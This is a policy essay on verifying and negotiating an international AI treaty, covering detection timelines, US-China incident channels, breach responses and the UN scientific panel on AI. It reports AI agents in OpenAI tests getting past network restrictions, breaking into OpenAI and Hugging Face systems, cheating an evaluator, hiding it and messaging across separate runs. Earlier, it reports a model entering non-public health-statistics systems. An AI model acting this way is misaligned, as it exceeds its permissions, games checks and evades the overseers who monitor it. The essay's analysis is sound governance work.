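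The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, because that is roughly what a first bomb would take, and it aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. AI has no equivalent figures. Cankaya lists as an open question how large secret training or use would have to be to matter.

In outline, a treaty on AI meets the standard if:

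time to detect + time to respond < time for the breach to pay off

If a treaty sets a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about eight months to exceed it. If governments take three months to respond, inspectors have five months to find the site. A search with a 30% chance of success each month would have an 83% chance of finding it in time. Raising that to 95% would require a monthly chance of 45%. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 hidden chips, the breach would take three weeks. Governments would probably be unable to detect it, agree that it happened and act on it in that time, even if the inspectors' equipment worked properly.

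Discovering a violation late is especially damaging with AI, because the violator keeps the model's weights. During the Cold War, a state that learned its rival had extra missiles could build more of its own, but by the time a state discovers a rival's finished model, the rival may already be using it to develop the next one.

Inspections that are likely to detect cheating can also deter it. Drawing on work in cryptography by Aumann and Lindell, Cankaya writes that a state has no incentive to cheat when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is greater than the expected gain. If a government expects to gain $10 billion and would lose $30 billion if caught, any chance above a third is enough. If it would lose only $5 billion, even certain detection won't deter it. The level of detection needed therefore depends partly on the penalties. A government that believes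 the first country to build superintelligence wins everything may expect a gain that no penalty can match. Deterrence can't be relied on against such a government, so verification has to detect cheating early enough for others to respond.

The same method can therefore be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another. Avellar and Grunewald consider a check worthwhile if it makes smuggling more expensive. That is reasonable for export controls, where stopping half of the smuggled chips is better than stopping none, but in a treaty between rivals, the other half could decide the outcome. Ansari suggests making equipment tamper-evident, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, so that inspectors will know if someone breaks in. This is much more achievable than making equipment that nobody can break into, and it works against states that want to cheat secretly. It doesn't help against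 a state that is willing to break the seals openly and race.

### Secrets, and cruder methods to begin with

The most serious political objection to verification is that it could expose secrets. Harack and colleagues call the tension between showing compliance and staying secure the central political challenge for some agreements. American and Chinese companies would each have to let equipment approved by the other country handle records of their most valuable software. Inspectors could also learn secrets by talking to staff and seeing how facilities are laid out. Military and intelligence secrets could be exposed too, because armies and intelligence agencies increasingly use the same kinds of chips as everyone else.

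Good engineering can answer part of the objection by letting only hashes and agreed verdicts leave the site, so that inspectors receive very little information. How well this protects a secret depends on the secret's size. If engineers could hold any leak to 1,000 bits a second, stealing a model with a trillion weights would take about 250 years, but stealing a page of text describing a new training method would take under half a minute. So weights may be fairly safe while ideas remain exposed, and rivals could use those ideas to get around a compute limit. Researchers who work on monitoring equipment should report how small a leak they can guarantee as well as how much cheating they can detect.

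States will probably be able to keep some secrets from inspectors. Harack and colleagues think that even after five years of serious effort, states could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent. They recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible, which would at least let inspectors visit the data centres without seeing those sites.

A first agreement may not need the advanced tools. Inspectors can count chips, satellites can watch large sites, and owners can switch machines off. A chip without power runs no computation that could be hidden or leak secrets, and satellites could detect heat from a large site that is supposed to be off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when monitoring leaves doubts, because the operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. David (in Somerville) (2026), who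 does not claim to be an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that if states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would let the data centres turn back on.

This reply works best for a treaty that stops a lot of computing, and worst for one meant to let business go on as usual below a cap. A shutdown would also cost the owner of 100,000 chips $4.8 million a day, at $2 per chip-hour. The chips cost about $3 billion, so a monitoring system that met Cankaya's target of 1% of that would cost about as much as a week of shutdown, and one at 10% would cost as much as just over two months. Companies with idle chips would therefore have a strong reason to help finish the tools. They would also press governments to accept unfinished ones, so before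 switching off any chips, the parties should set the standard each tool must meet.

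## Political and legal questions that need answers

A blind trial can show how long inspectors take to find a hidden cluster, but not whether a government would punish a rival caught hiding one, or whether China would sign a limit that leaves the United States ahead. Those answers depend on what officials want and what their laws allow, so researchers have to ask people, study older treaties or run exercises in which players act out the decision.

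| Question | Suitable method | What would count as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who must join? | Chip inventories, economic modelling | A list of states whose absence would let an outsider pass the limit within a year |
| What does restraint cost? | Economic modelling | A range for each party, and the assumption that affects it most |
| Will unequal states accept limits? | Interviews with officials, mock negotiations | The worst terms each side would still sign |
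| How do duties reach companies? | Legal analysis | Draft laws that each party's lawyers expect to survive in court |
| Which responses to a breach are credible? | Simulation exercises | Responses that players carry out, and how long they take |
| What ends the agreement? | Legal analysis, track-two dialogue (talks between unofficial experts from rival states) | Conditions that experts from both sides would judge the same way |

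### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, and little came of them. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. A few interviews beforehand might have revealed this mismatch.

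The United States and China tried again after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a dialogue. By July the roles had partly reversed. Reuters' sources, cited by Quartz (2026), said that Bessent would lead for the United States and that China now wanted technical rather than political talks. The first exchange took place during trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

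Trump expected no AI guardrails from the U.S.-China summit in Washington. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The summit did produce a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which nearly match. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI", and it promises another exchange "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026". In a treaty, the difference in names could decide whether an ordinary chatbot's failure counts as an incident.

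Bessent has said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that the public statements don't specify what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

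The November exchange may not have taken place. On 11 November, Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) announced a new round in its headline, but Bessent had said only that work on one had begun. By 17 November, the governments had not named a date. A week later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a meeting by 5 December.

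Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent was more specific, saying that humans would stay involved in military decisions. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring once to "any military decisions" and once only to launching a major operation. Under the second version, an army could let AI choose individual targets once an operation had begun. Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2024, so Shenzhen could extend that principle considerably, but somebody needs to write down how far. Trump and Xi will have another chance to settle this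 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What a binding duty to warn would require

The incident channel is a promising place to start because a duty to warn doesn't restrict what anyone builds, and there is a good precedent for it. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government admitted nothing for two days, by which time Swedish technicians had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that obliges states to report such accidents at once. The convention leaves the threshold for reporting vague and makes reports of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary, an exemption that armies would probably also want for AI.

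To turn the channel into a legal duty, negotiators need answers to at least eight questions:

| Question | How older agreements answered it | How to find an answer for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | Under the International Health Regulations, a state reports an outbreak if it answers yes to any two of four questions, such as whether the event is unusual | American and Chinese officials separately sort the same 50 past incidents |
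| Whose incident is it? | In the nuclear convention, the state with jurisdiction or control over the facility must report | Lawyers work through cases with the developer, data centre and victim in different countries |
| How soon must a state report? | Within 24 hours of assessing the event, under the Health Regulations | Timed exercises that start with the first warning sign inside a company |
| Who answers? | Washington and Moscow opened risk-reduction centres in 1988 and staffed them day and night | Unannounced test messages |
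| What must the message contain? | The nuclear convention lists items such as the time, place and nature of the accident | Security agencies mark the items they would refuse to share |
| What must the sender do next? | In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that the owner of a weapon in an accident must try to make it harmless | Simulations of an ambiguous incident |
| Can the recipient use a report against the sender? | Air-accident investigators look for causes and leave blame to others | Interviews with prosecutors and company lawyers |
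| What happens to a state that stays silent? | The Health Regulations set no penalty | Mock negotiations over possible penalties |

The threshold is probably the hardest of these. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health-statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The developer was American and the system Australian, so an official could reasonably say that Beijing had no need to know. Another might reply that the next system entered could be Chinese. The volume of alerts matters too. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, about one a day. If a tenth of them crossed the threshold, officials would have to handle an alert about every ten days, which seems manageable. If half did, they might stop reading the alerts carefully.

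Staffing an AI channel matters because one side may decline to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to speak to the US defence secretary. An AI channel that either side can ignore during a dispute would fail when it was most useful. Test messages in calm periods would reveal some problems, but not whether either side would refuse to answer during a dispute.

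Interviews suggest that the Chinese side has thought about several of these questions. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, draws on conversations with people in both countries, including someone involved in the Chinese negotiations. It calls for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share and how to deal with a failure to report. The person involved in the negotiations also said that the two governments had very little time in September, so they planned to discuss specifics in November. The commentary gives American officials concrete points to ask about, although an unnamed source in state media doesn't establish China's negotiating position.

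Even a perfect alert arrives after something has gone wrong, so Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent expects pre-release checks to be on the agenda as well, though China's public summary didn't mention them.

### Who has to join, and at what cost

A duty to warn can work between two countries, but a limit on training can't if companies can avoid it by training in a third. About 8,000 chips can reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year, so such a cap needs the consent of every state where somebody could assemble that many, or a way to keep chips out of the states that refuse. Chinese companies already rent computing power in data centres abroad, and Washington moved to restrict this three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A treaty would have to specify whether the host state, the customer's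 government or both have authority over such a data centre.

The agreement also needs to include the places that make the chips, above all Taiwan, but Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory and would not accept it as a party. Other international bodies have found ways around this. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its reactors although Taiwan is not a member. Lawyers could work out now which model would suit chip factories.

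States also have to decide how many of them must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Any one of 44 named states can keep the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications, provided that those states accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. A similar rule for AI could require ratification by states that account for, say, 90% of the world's AI chips. In practice, that would give the United States and China a veto without naming them, and no small state could hold up the rest.

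Economic models can show what would persuade more countries to join an agreement. In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus modelled climate agreements among 15 regions. Without penalties for outsiders, no large coalition was stable, because each region did better by staying out and benefiting from the others' emissions cuts. A small tariff on outsiders' exports made a large coalition stable. For AI, members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders instead. Whether that would be enough depends on how much outsiders expect to gain from AI, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

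A government deciding whether restraint is worth its price is in effect judging whether:

fall in the risk of disaster × chance that the rival complies × damage from a disaster > cost of restraint

Suppose a year of restraint costs a country 1% of its annual output, and the disaster it fears would destroy a full year's output. If its rival is certain to comply, restraint is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of disaster by more than one percentage point. If the chance of compliance is 50%, restraint has to lower the risk by more than two points. Better verification can therefore make a pact attractive to a government that isn't especially worried about AI. This calculation leaves out the harm a country would suffer if it held back and its rival didn't, which many officials see as the main drawback.

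Governments' belief in the danger matters at least as much as the economics. According to Finke, states accepted unprecedented inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Finke assumes that governments negotiating limits on AI would be similarly alarmed, but nothing Trump said in Shenzhen supports that assumption.

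### Whether an American lead helps or prevents a deal

In May, Bessent called keeping the US lead in AI "of utmost importance" and said it was the reason Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails, as Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). A state that is behind has less to lose from a common limit and more to fear from a race. Unequal states have accepted unequal terms before. In 1922, Japan agreed to keep its battleship fleet at three-fifths the size of the American and British fleets. American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Washington knew the smallest fleet Japan would accept. Planners today have to use interviews to learn what terms a state would accept.

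The opposing argument is that states accept limits when they are roughly equal. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it offered to give them up to an international authority once controls were in place. The Soviet Union refused, since everyone else would have had to stop work while the Americans still had the bomb. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly comparable. Even Japan, which had accepted the naval treaty, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, after years of resentment about the ratio.

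A pact's effect on the American lead, which Finke estimates at about seven months, depends on the kind of limit it sets. If it froze each country at its present level, the lead would become permanent, and China would have good reason to refuse. If the pact instead capped both countries at today's American level, China would catch up in about seven months if its progress continued at the same pace, and the United States would give up the advantage that Bessent wants to protect.

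The events of 2026 only partly fit Bessent's argument. China agreed to talk while it was behind, but it hasn't accepted any limit on its AI development. In Shenzhen, the United States was more reluctant than China, even though it was ahead. Trump said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology, while Xi called for it to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Perhaps a country's lead makes its rival willing to talk but also makes the leading country itself unwilling to sign an agreement. The American reluctance may also just reflect Trump's views.

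A mock negotiation could test this by running the same draft treaty several times and telling the players in each session that the gap is 2, 7 or 18 months. After more than 40 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and AI companies, the organisers reported that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Most of the players were not officials, however. An American who plays China may also reveal mainly what Americans think of China, so Chinese players should take the Chinese side.

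The stronger party can also compensate the weaker one for accepting unequal terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised access to civilian nuclear technology to states without nuclear weapons. The equivalent for AI would be "chips for safety", in which Washington eases export controls in return for Chinese commitments. The Carnegie Endowment says the United States should reject any such deal. One good reason for caution is that China would keep the chips even if it later broke its commitments. The offer may also be losing value. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy, because it is building its own chip industry.

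### Whether a pact needs trust

Wagman's view that a pact with enforceable brakes could work without trust has some support from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties while aiming missiles at each other.

Others think that distrust can stop states from ever building the system of checks. Brookings fellow Kyle Chan, cited by EconoTimes, warns that it could hinder progress and suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Some sceptics think the talks themselves could backfire, and even supporters are wary of trusting China, according to Semafor. In Finke's pessimistic scenario, where no state can remotely halt another's AI development, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation, which assumes that other states still care about that reputation.

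The two sides are partly talking about different clauses. Inspections can support a compute cap but not the incident channel. If Beijing reports that a model has escaped and that engineers have contained it, Washington has no quick way to check either statement. It also has to trust that a warning isn't a trick to make it shut down its own systems. The incident channel, a modest first step, therefore needs more trust than the ambitious treaty, although a false alert does much less harm than a hidden training run. Negotiators could reduce the problem by requiring each alert to include evidence the recipient can test, such as a sample of malicious code.

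Experts can sometimes arrange monitoring that governments won't. In May 1986, while Washington and Moscow disagreed over nuclear testing, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, reached an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. By July, American seismologists were running instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. This showed that Moscow would tolerate foreign monitors there, two years before the governments' own joint experiment, though it didn't settle the official dispute. A comparable project for AI would put Chinese monitoring equipment in one American data centre and American equipment in a Chinese one, starting with machines that do no secret work.

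### From states to companies and published weights

A treaty binds states, but companies train most frontier models. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by requiring each party to pass criminal laws that cover everyone under its jurisdiction. How well that works depends on each country's courts. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty obligation isn't automatically enforceable in American courts without an act of Congress. Judges may also read such an act narrowly. Prosecutors used the law that implements the chemical convention against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's door handle and letterbox, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that Congress hadn't meant the law to cover such a local crime.

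American negotiators should have the domestic law drafted alongside the treaty. Otherwise, they may promise Beijing something that Congress won't pass or the courts won't uphold. China's government can direct companies more easily, so the harder problem there is for outsiders to find out whether it has told them to stop. Interviews with company lawyers in both countries could show which duties the companies would contest. Some executives may welcome a limit that also binds their competitors. Finke notes that in 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

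Published weights are harder to control. Once a developer has put a model online, thousands of people may have copies, and no government can recall them. A treaty could ban future releases above some level of ability, require websites to remove banned files, or restrict which models large data centres may run. The last option would not stop anyone from using a small model at home. American law might also prevent a ban on publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. People can't read model weights as they read code, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the same protection applies. If drafters rely on a ban, they need a legal opinion on this before they sign.

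### Which responses to a breach are credible

A threat deters only if the rival believes that the punisher would be better off carrying it out than letting the breach pass. This rules out several responses that seem strong. The UN Security Council can't punish the United States or China, since each has a veto. Few governments would believe a threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed state, because doing so would be so dangerous. Trade sanctions are more believable, but they work only if the target still has something to lose. The United States already restricts China's access to the best American chips, so it can't use that restriction again to punish a breach. China could cut off rare earths, but those supplies are already part of the trade dispute.

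The most credible response to a breach may be to stop complying too, since a government would probably prefer racing to being the only one that holds back. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets one party to a bilateral treaty suspend or end it after a serious breach by the other. But this would end everyone's protection. Drafters could add a smaller step, such as allowing the injured party one training run as large as the illegal one. That would prevent the violator from gaining a lasting lead, but it would also result in two dangerous models instead of one.

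Governments may also respond to a breach too slowly. The calculation in the previous section gave them three months, but the United States publicly accused Russia of violating a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2014 and withdrew only in 2019. A simulation could measure how long officials take to respond when the evidence is incomplete and allies disagree. Players should start with the inspectors' raw findings instead of being told that China has cheated, because deciding whether a breach occurred is the slowest step.

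### What should end the agreement

A state that accepts limits will want to know how they end. Finke studied the exit clauses of eight older agreements and found that none named a specific condition that would void the whole treaty. The clauses mostly cover what happens when one state wants to leave early. He then graded seven possible conditions for relaxing a compute cap. His four standards were whether the condition tracks the real risk, whether everyone can tell that the parties have met it, how much sovereignty it leaves them, and whether it has worked before.

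| What relaxes or ends the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the limits are permanent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
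| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition that the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke weighs accuracy most heavily, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. If the grades are worth 3, 2 and 1 points and the four standards have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, progress in preparedness scores 23 out of 30 and the absence of incidents comes second with 21. The second score is a reason to doubt the grades, since Finke calls an absence of incidents weak evidence of safety because existing models could behave well while the next generation did not.

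"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, but nobody knows how much of it is enough. Finke considers three kinds of technical evidence: mathematical proof that a system meets safety requirements, a full explanation of its outputs in terms people understand, and failed attempts to break its safeguards. An experiment he cites shows that the last kind can mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours in total on a model, and none of them got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Countries that relied on the first result to lift a treaty's limits would have lifted them too soon.

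Finke's two-stage agreement lets the parties settle the conditions later. It requires four months' notice for withdrawal, while about 72% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites required longer. He would leave out the right to withdraw if no state outside the agreement could develop frontier AI, partly because withdrawal clauses cause disputes. For example, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many of the treaty's parties still don't recognise that it has left.

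Even without a withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention lets the parties end a treaty by consent, and a fundamental change of circumstances can occasionally justify leaving. Finke thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify as such a change. Lawyers from the main parties should compare their readings of that rule before signing, because a state that expects to use it may readily accept a "permanent" limit.

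As a first step towards agreed conditions, Finke proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China which risks matter most and which remedies look promising. He expects many contradictory answers and no clear majority. The survey could still be useful if it asked each expert what result would change their mind. If experts in both countries named the same result, it would be a candidate for the treaty.

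## Setting up a scientific body whose findings states accept

Finke's survey would show what experts in two countries think. A treaty needs firmer findings that a government accepts even when they count against its own interests, for instance by supporting a lower compute limit for its companies. Governments have often asked standing scientific panels for such findings. These panels produce scientific assessments, which are expert reviews of existing evidence, and do no experiments of their own. AI now has two such panels, and both borrow features from the body that reviews climate science.

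### The climate panel

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It now has 195 member governments. Scientists in three working groups review the research on the climate, the effects of warming and ways to limit it. They write long reports, and government delegates then approve a short summary line by line. The scientists attend and can reject wording that the research doesn't support.

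In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length over how to describe the human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait pressed for weaker wording, and the final text called the influence "discernible". A government can still dismiss a sentence that its own delegate approved, but doing so is awkward. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report.

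### Two bodies for AI

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. According to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, a diverse group of writers produced the first, interim version by May 2024, and representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the UN could comment or record a dissent. Ireland's representative objected that the tone was "excessively negative". China's representative was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the contributors' list in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024).

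The first full edition came out in January 2025. By October its writers had published an interim update because they thought AI was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The 2026 edition has 220 pages, draws on 100 experts and makes no specific policy recommendations.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader political base. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, member states agreed to create the panel. The General Assembly founded it by consensus on 26 August 2025, in the same resolution that set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 places, according to the panel's *FAQ*.

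The consensus had broken down by the time the Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states didn't vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

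The members first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes methods for evaluating AI as underdeveloped and the institutions that could assess it independently as "embryonic". According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, the report also says the evidence is too uneven for firm conclusions on some subjects, including AI's effect on whole economies and its environmental footprint. The economic and environmental gaps wouldn't delay any of the three draft agreements examined earlier, but the weakness of evaluations would.

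| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change, its effects and responses | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Who takes part | Scientists, mostly nominated by governments | Independent writers, with advisers from governments | 40 people serving in a personal capacity |
| Who approves the text | Governments, for the summary | The chair | The panel |
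| Main evidence | Peer-reviewed research | Published sources, some without peer review | Existing research and company disclosures |
| Interval | Five to seven years | One year, plus updates | One year, plus short briefs |

### Mandate

A broad mandate attracts more governments. China asked the UN panel to treat help for countries with less AI expertise as a "core issue", and many developing countries care more about access to AI than about superintelligence. But the panel's preliminary report covers seven fields, from agriculture to child safety, so its 40 members average fewer than six per field. The Safety Report can cover frontier models in more depth, but it matters less to governments that mainly want AI's benefits.

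The UN panel's mandate excludes military AI. Several powers would probably have fought the panel's creation harder without that exclusion, but it also means the panel can't examine whether an army's data centres could hide a training run, one of the things a rival would most want to know.

Like the IPCC, both AI bodies avoid prescribing policy. This lets a government accept the facts without accepting anyone's remedy.

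### Members

The 40 UN members speak for themselves and not for their governments. No country may have more than two, and the United States and China have two each. In the negotiations, developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a limited channel for governments to guide the panel, while richer countries resisted any such influence, according to Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. (Oweke had represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI.)

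The richer countries mostly got their way, which protects the scientists but leaves governments with little stake in the result. An American member can endorse a finding without committing the US government to anything. Members chosen by their governments can commit those governments further, as the delegations at the 1958 nuclear-test conference did, but they may also come with instructions from them.

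### Who approves the text

When governments approve a report line by line, they share responsibility for its findings. But this also lets the most reluctant government influence every sentence, and critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. In 2024, Britain instead gave the chair of the Safety Report full editorial control. This was quick, but a government that disliked the text could blame one person for it.

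The UN panel needs nobody's approval. Its members declare "broad consensus", with no member expected to endorse every point. However, the founding resolution doesn't lay down how they should reach agreement, and before they had written anything, Britain's representative urged them to publish their procedures. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the first report smooths over disagreements the panel has a mandate to document. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that had proposed the panel.)

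Negotiators need to know how the panel's members split on a finding. If 38 of 40 experts think a test predicts real danger, and the two who disagree are the only two from China, the finding isn't ready for a treaty with China. The panel could also copy the IPCC's fixed scale of likelihood, on which "likely" means at least a 66% chance and "very likely" at least 90%.

A compromise between the two systems might suit a treaty best. The panel would write its long report alone, and governments would approve line by line only the few findings that the treaty's clauses depend on. Delegates might be able to approve five sentences in a week.

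### What evidence counts

Peer review filters out some mistakes. In 2007 the IPCC wrongly reported that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, a claim it took from a campaign group's publication, and the error damaged its reputation. But a panel on AI that waited for peer review would miss most of the recent evidence, because researchers often publish without it and companies keep much of their data private.

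Using the companies' own evidence also has drawbacks. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel relies heavily on developers' figures for what AI can do, even though it warns about developers assessing their own systems. When Pouget and colleagues examined the Safety Report, it had no way to use confidential data. They suggest that trusted intermediaries, such as AI safety institutes, could collect companies' data and remove the sensitive parts before passing it on. Rival states would then have to trust the intermediary, and the Chinese government, for example, would want to know what an American institute had removed.

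### How often it reports

A slow reporting cycle allows several rounds of review, but AI advances so fast that such a cycle is hardly practical. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would double 20 times in six years, so an IPCC-style report would begin with systems that were no longer in use. Even an annual report can be out of date within months. The UN panel's July report cites a study that found a doubling time of four to seven months, and METR's November estimate was already shorter.

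The UN panel may write short briefs between annual reports whenever it thinks an issue requires one. Oweke notes that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Less scrutiny seems acceptable for a warning about something that has just happened, but not for a number that will go into a treaty.

### Conflicts of interest

Most people who understand frontier AI have worked for a developer or taken money from someone with a stake in it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) nevertheless recommended a core committee with no direct ties to industry or government. The General Assembly did not adopt that restriction. Oweke counts four panel members who work mainly for big American technology companies, and Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* identifies one at Google DeepMind and one at Microsoft.

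The panel's donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues found no amounts or conditions for these donations in the July report, and no declarations of individual members' interests. They say this isn't evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

In September, Ahmed (2026) made the charge more specific, reporting in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. It generally answers such concerns by saying that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict.

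Disclosure is a weak safeguard if outsiders can't read the declarations, and it doesn't settle who should stay out of which discussion. This matters because the panel had just published a brief about OpenAI. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a standing committee review confidential ones. The IPCC adopted its policy only in 2011, 23 years after its founding, so the UN panel isn't unusually late. But the industry it studies has far more money at stake in the findings, and Tucker and colleagues reasonably ask for public declarations, rules on when members must step aside, and pooled funding so that no donor is tied to a particular report.

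Bengio's several roles raise a different problem. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, notes that Britain awarded Mila a £720,000 contract without competition, and that the first reason it gave was Bengio's position as chair of the Safety Report. Bengio also joined the board of a research programme that funds a project Bengio leads. Kahl argues that each role may be properly run while nobody checks how they fit together. Since Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, agreement between its report and the Safety Report is weaker confirmation than it would be if different people led them.

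### A worked example: the Hugging Face brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) got past network restrictions during OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests. They broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The agents also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and passed messages between test runs that were meant to stay separate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

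The known damage was limited. Scientific American reported that the intruder had accessed several credentials and some internal datasets, and that Hugging Face had found no sign of changes to its public models.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion, and OpenAI confirmed five days later, on 21 July, that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The UN panel published its brief two months later, on 21 September. It issued an "advance unedited version" so that leaders arriving for the General Assembly could read it.

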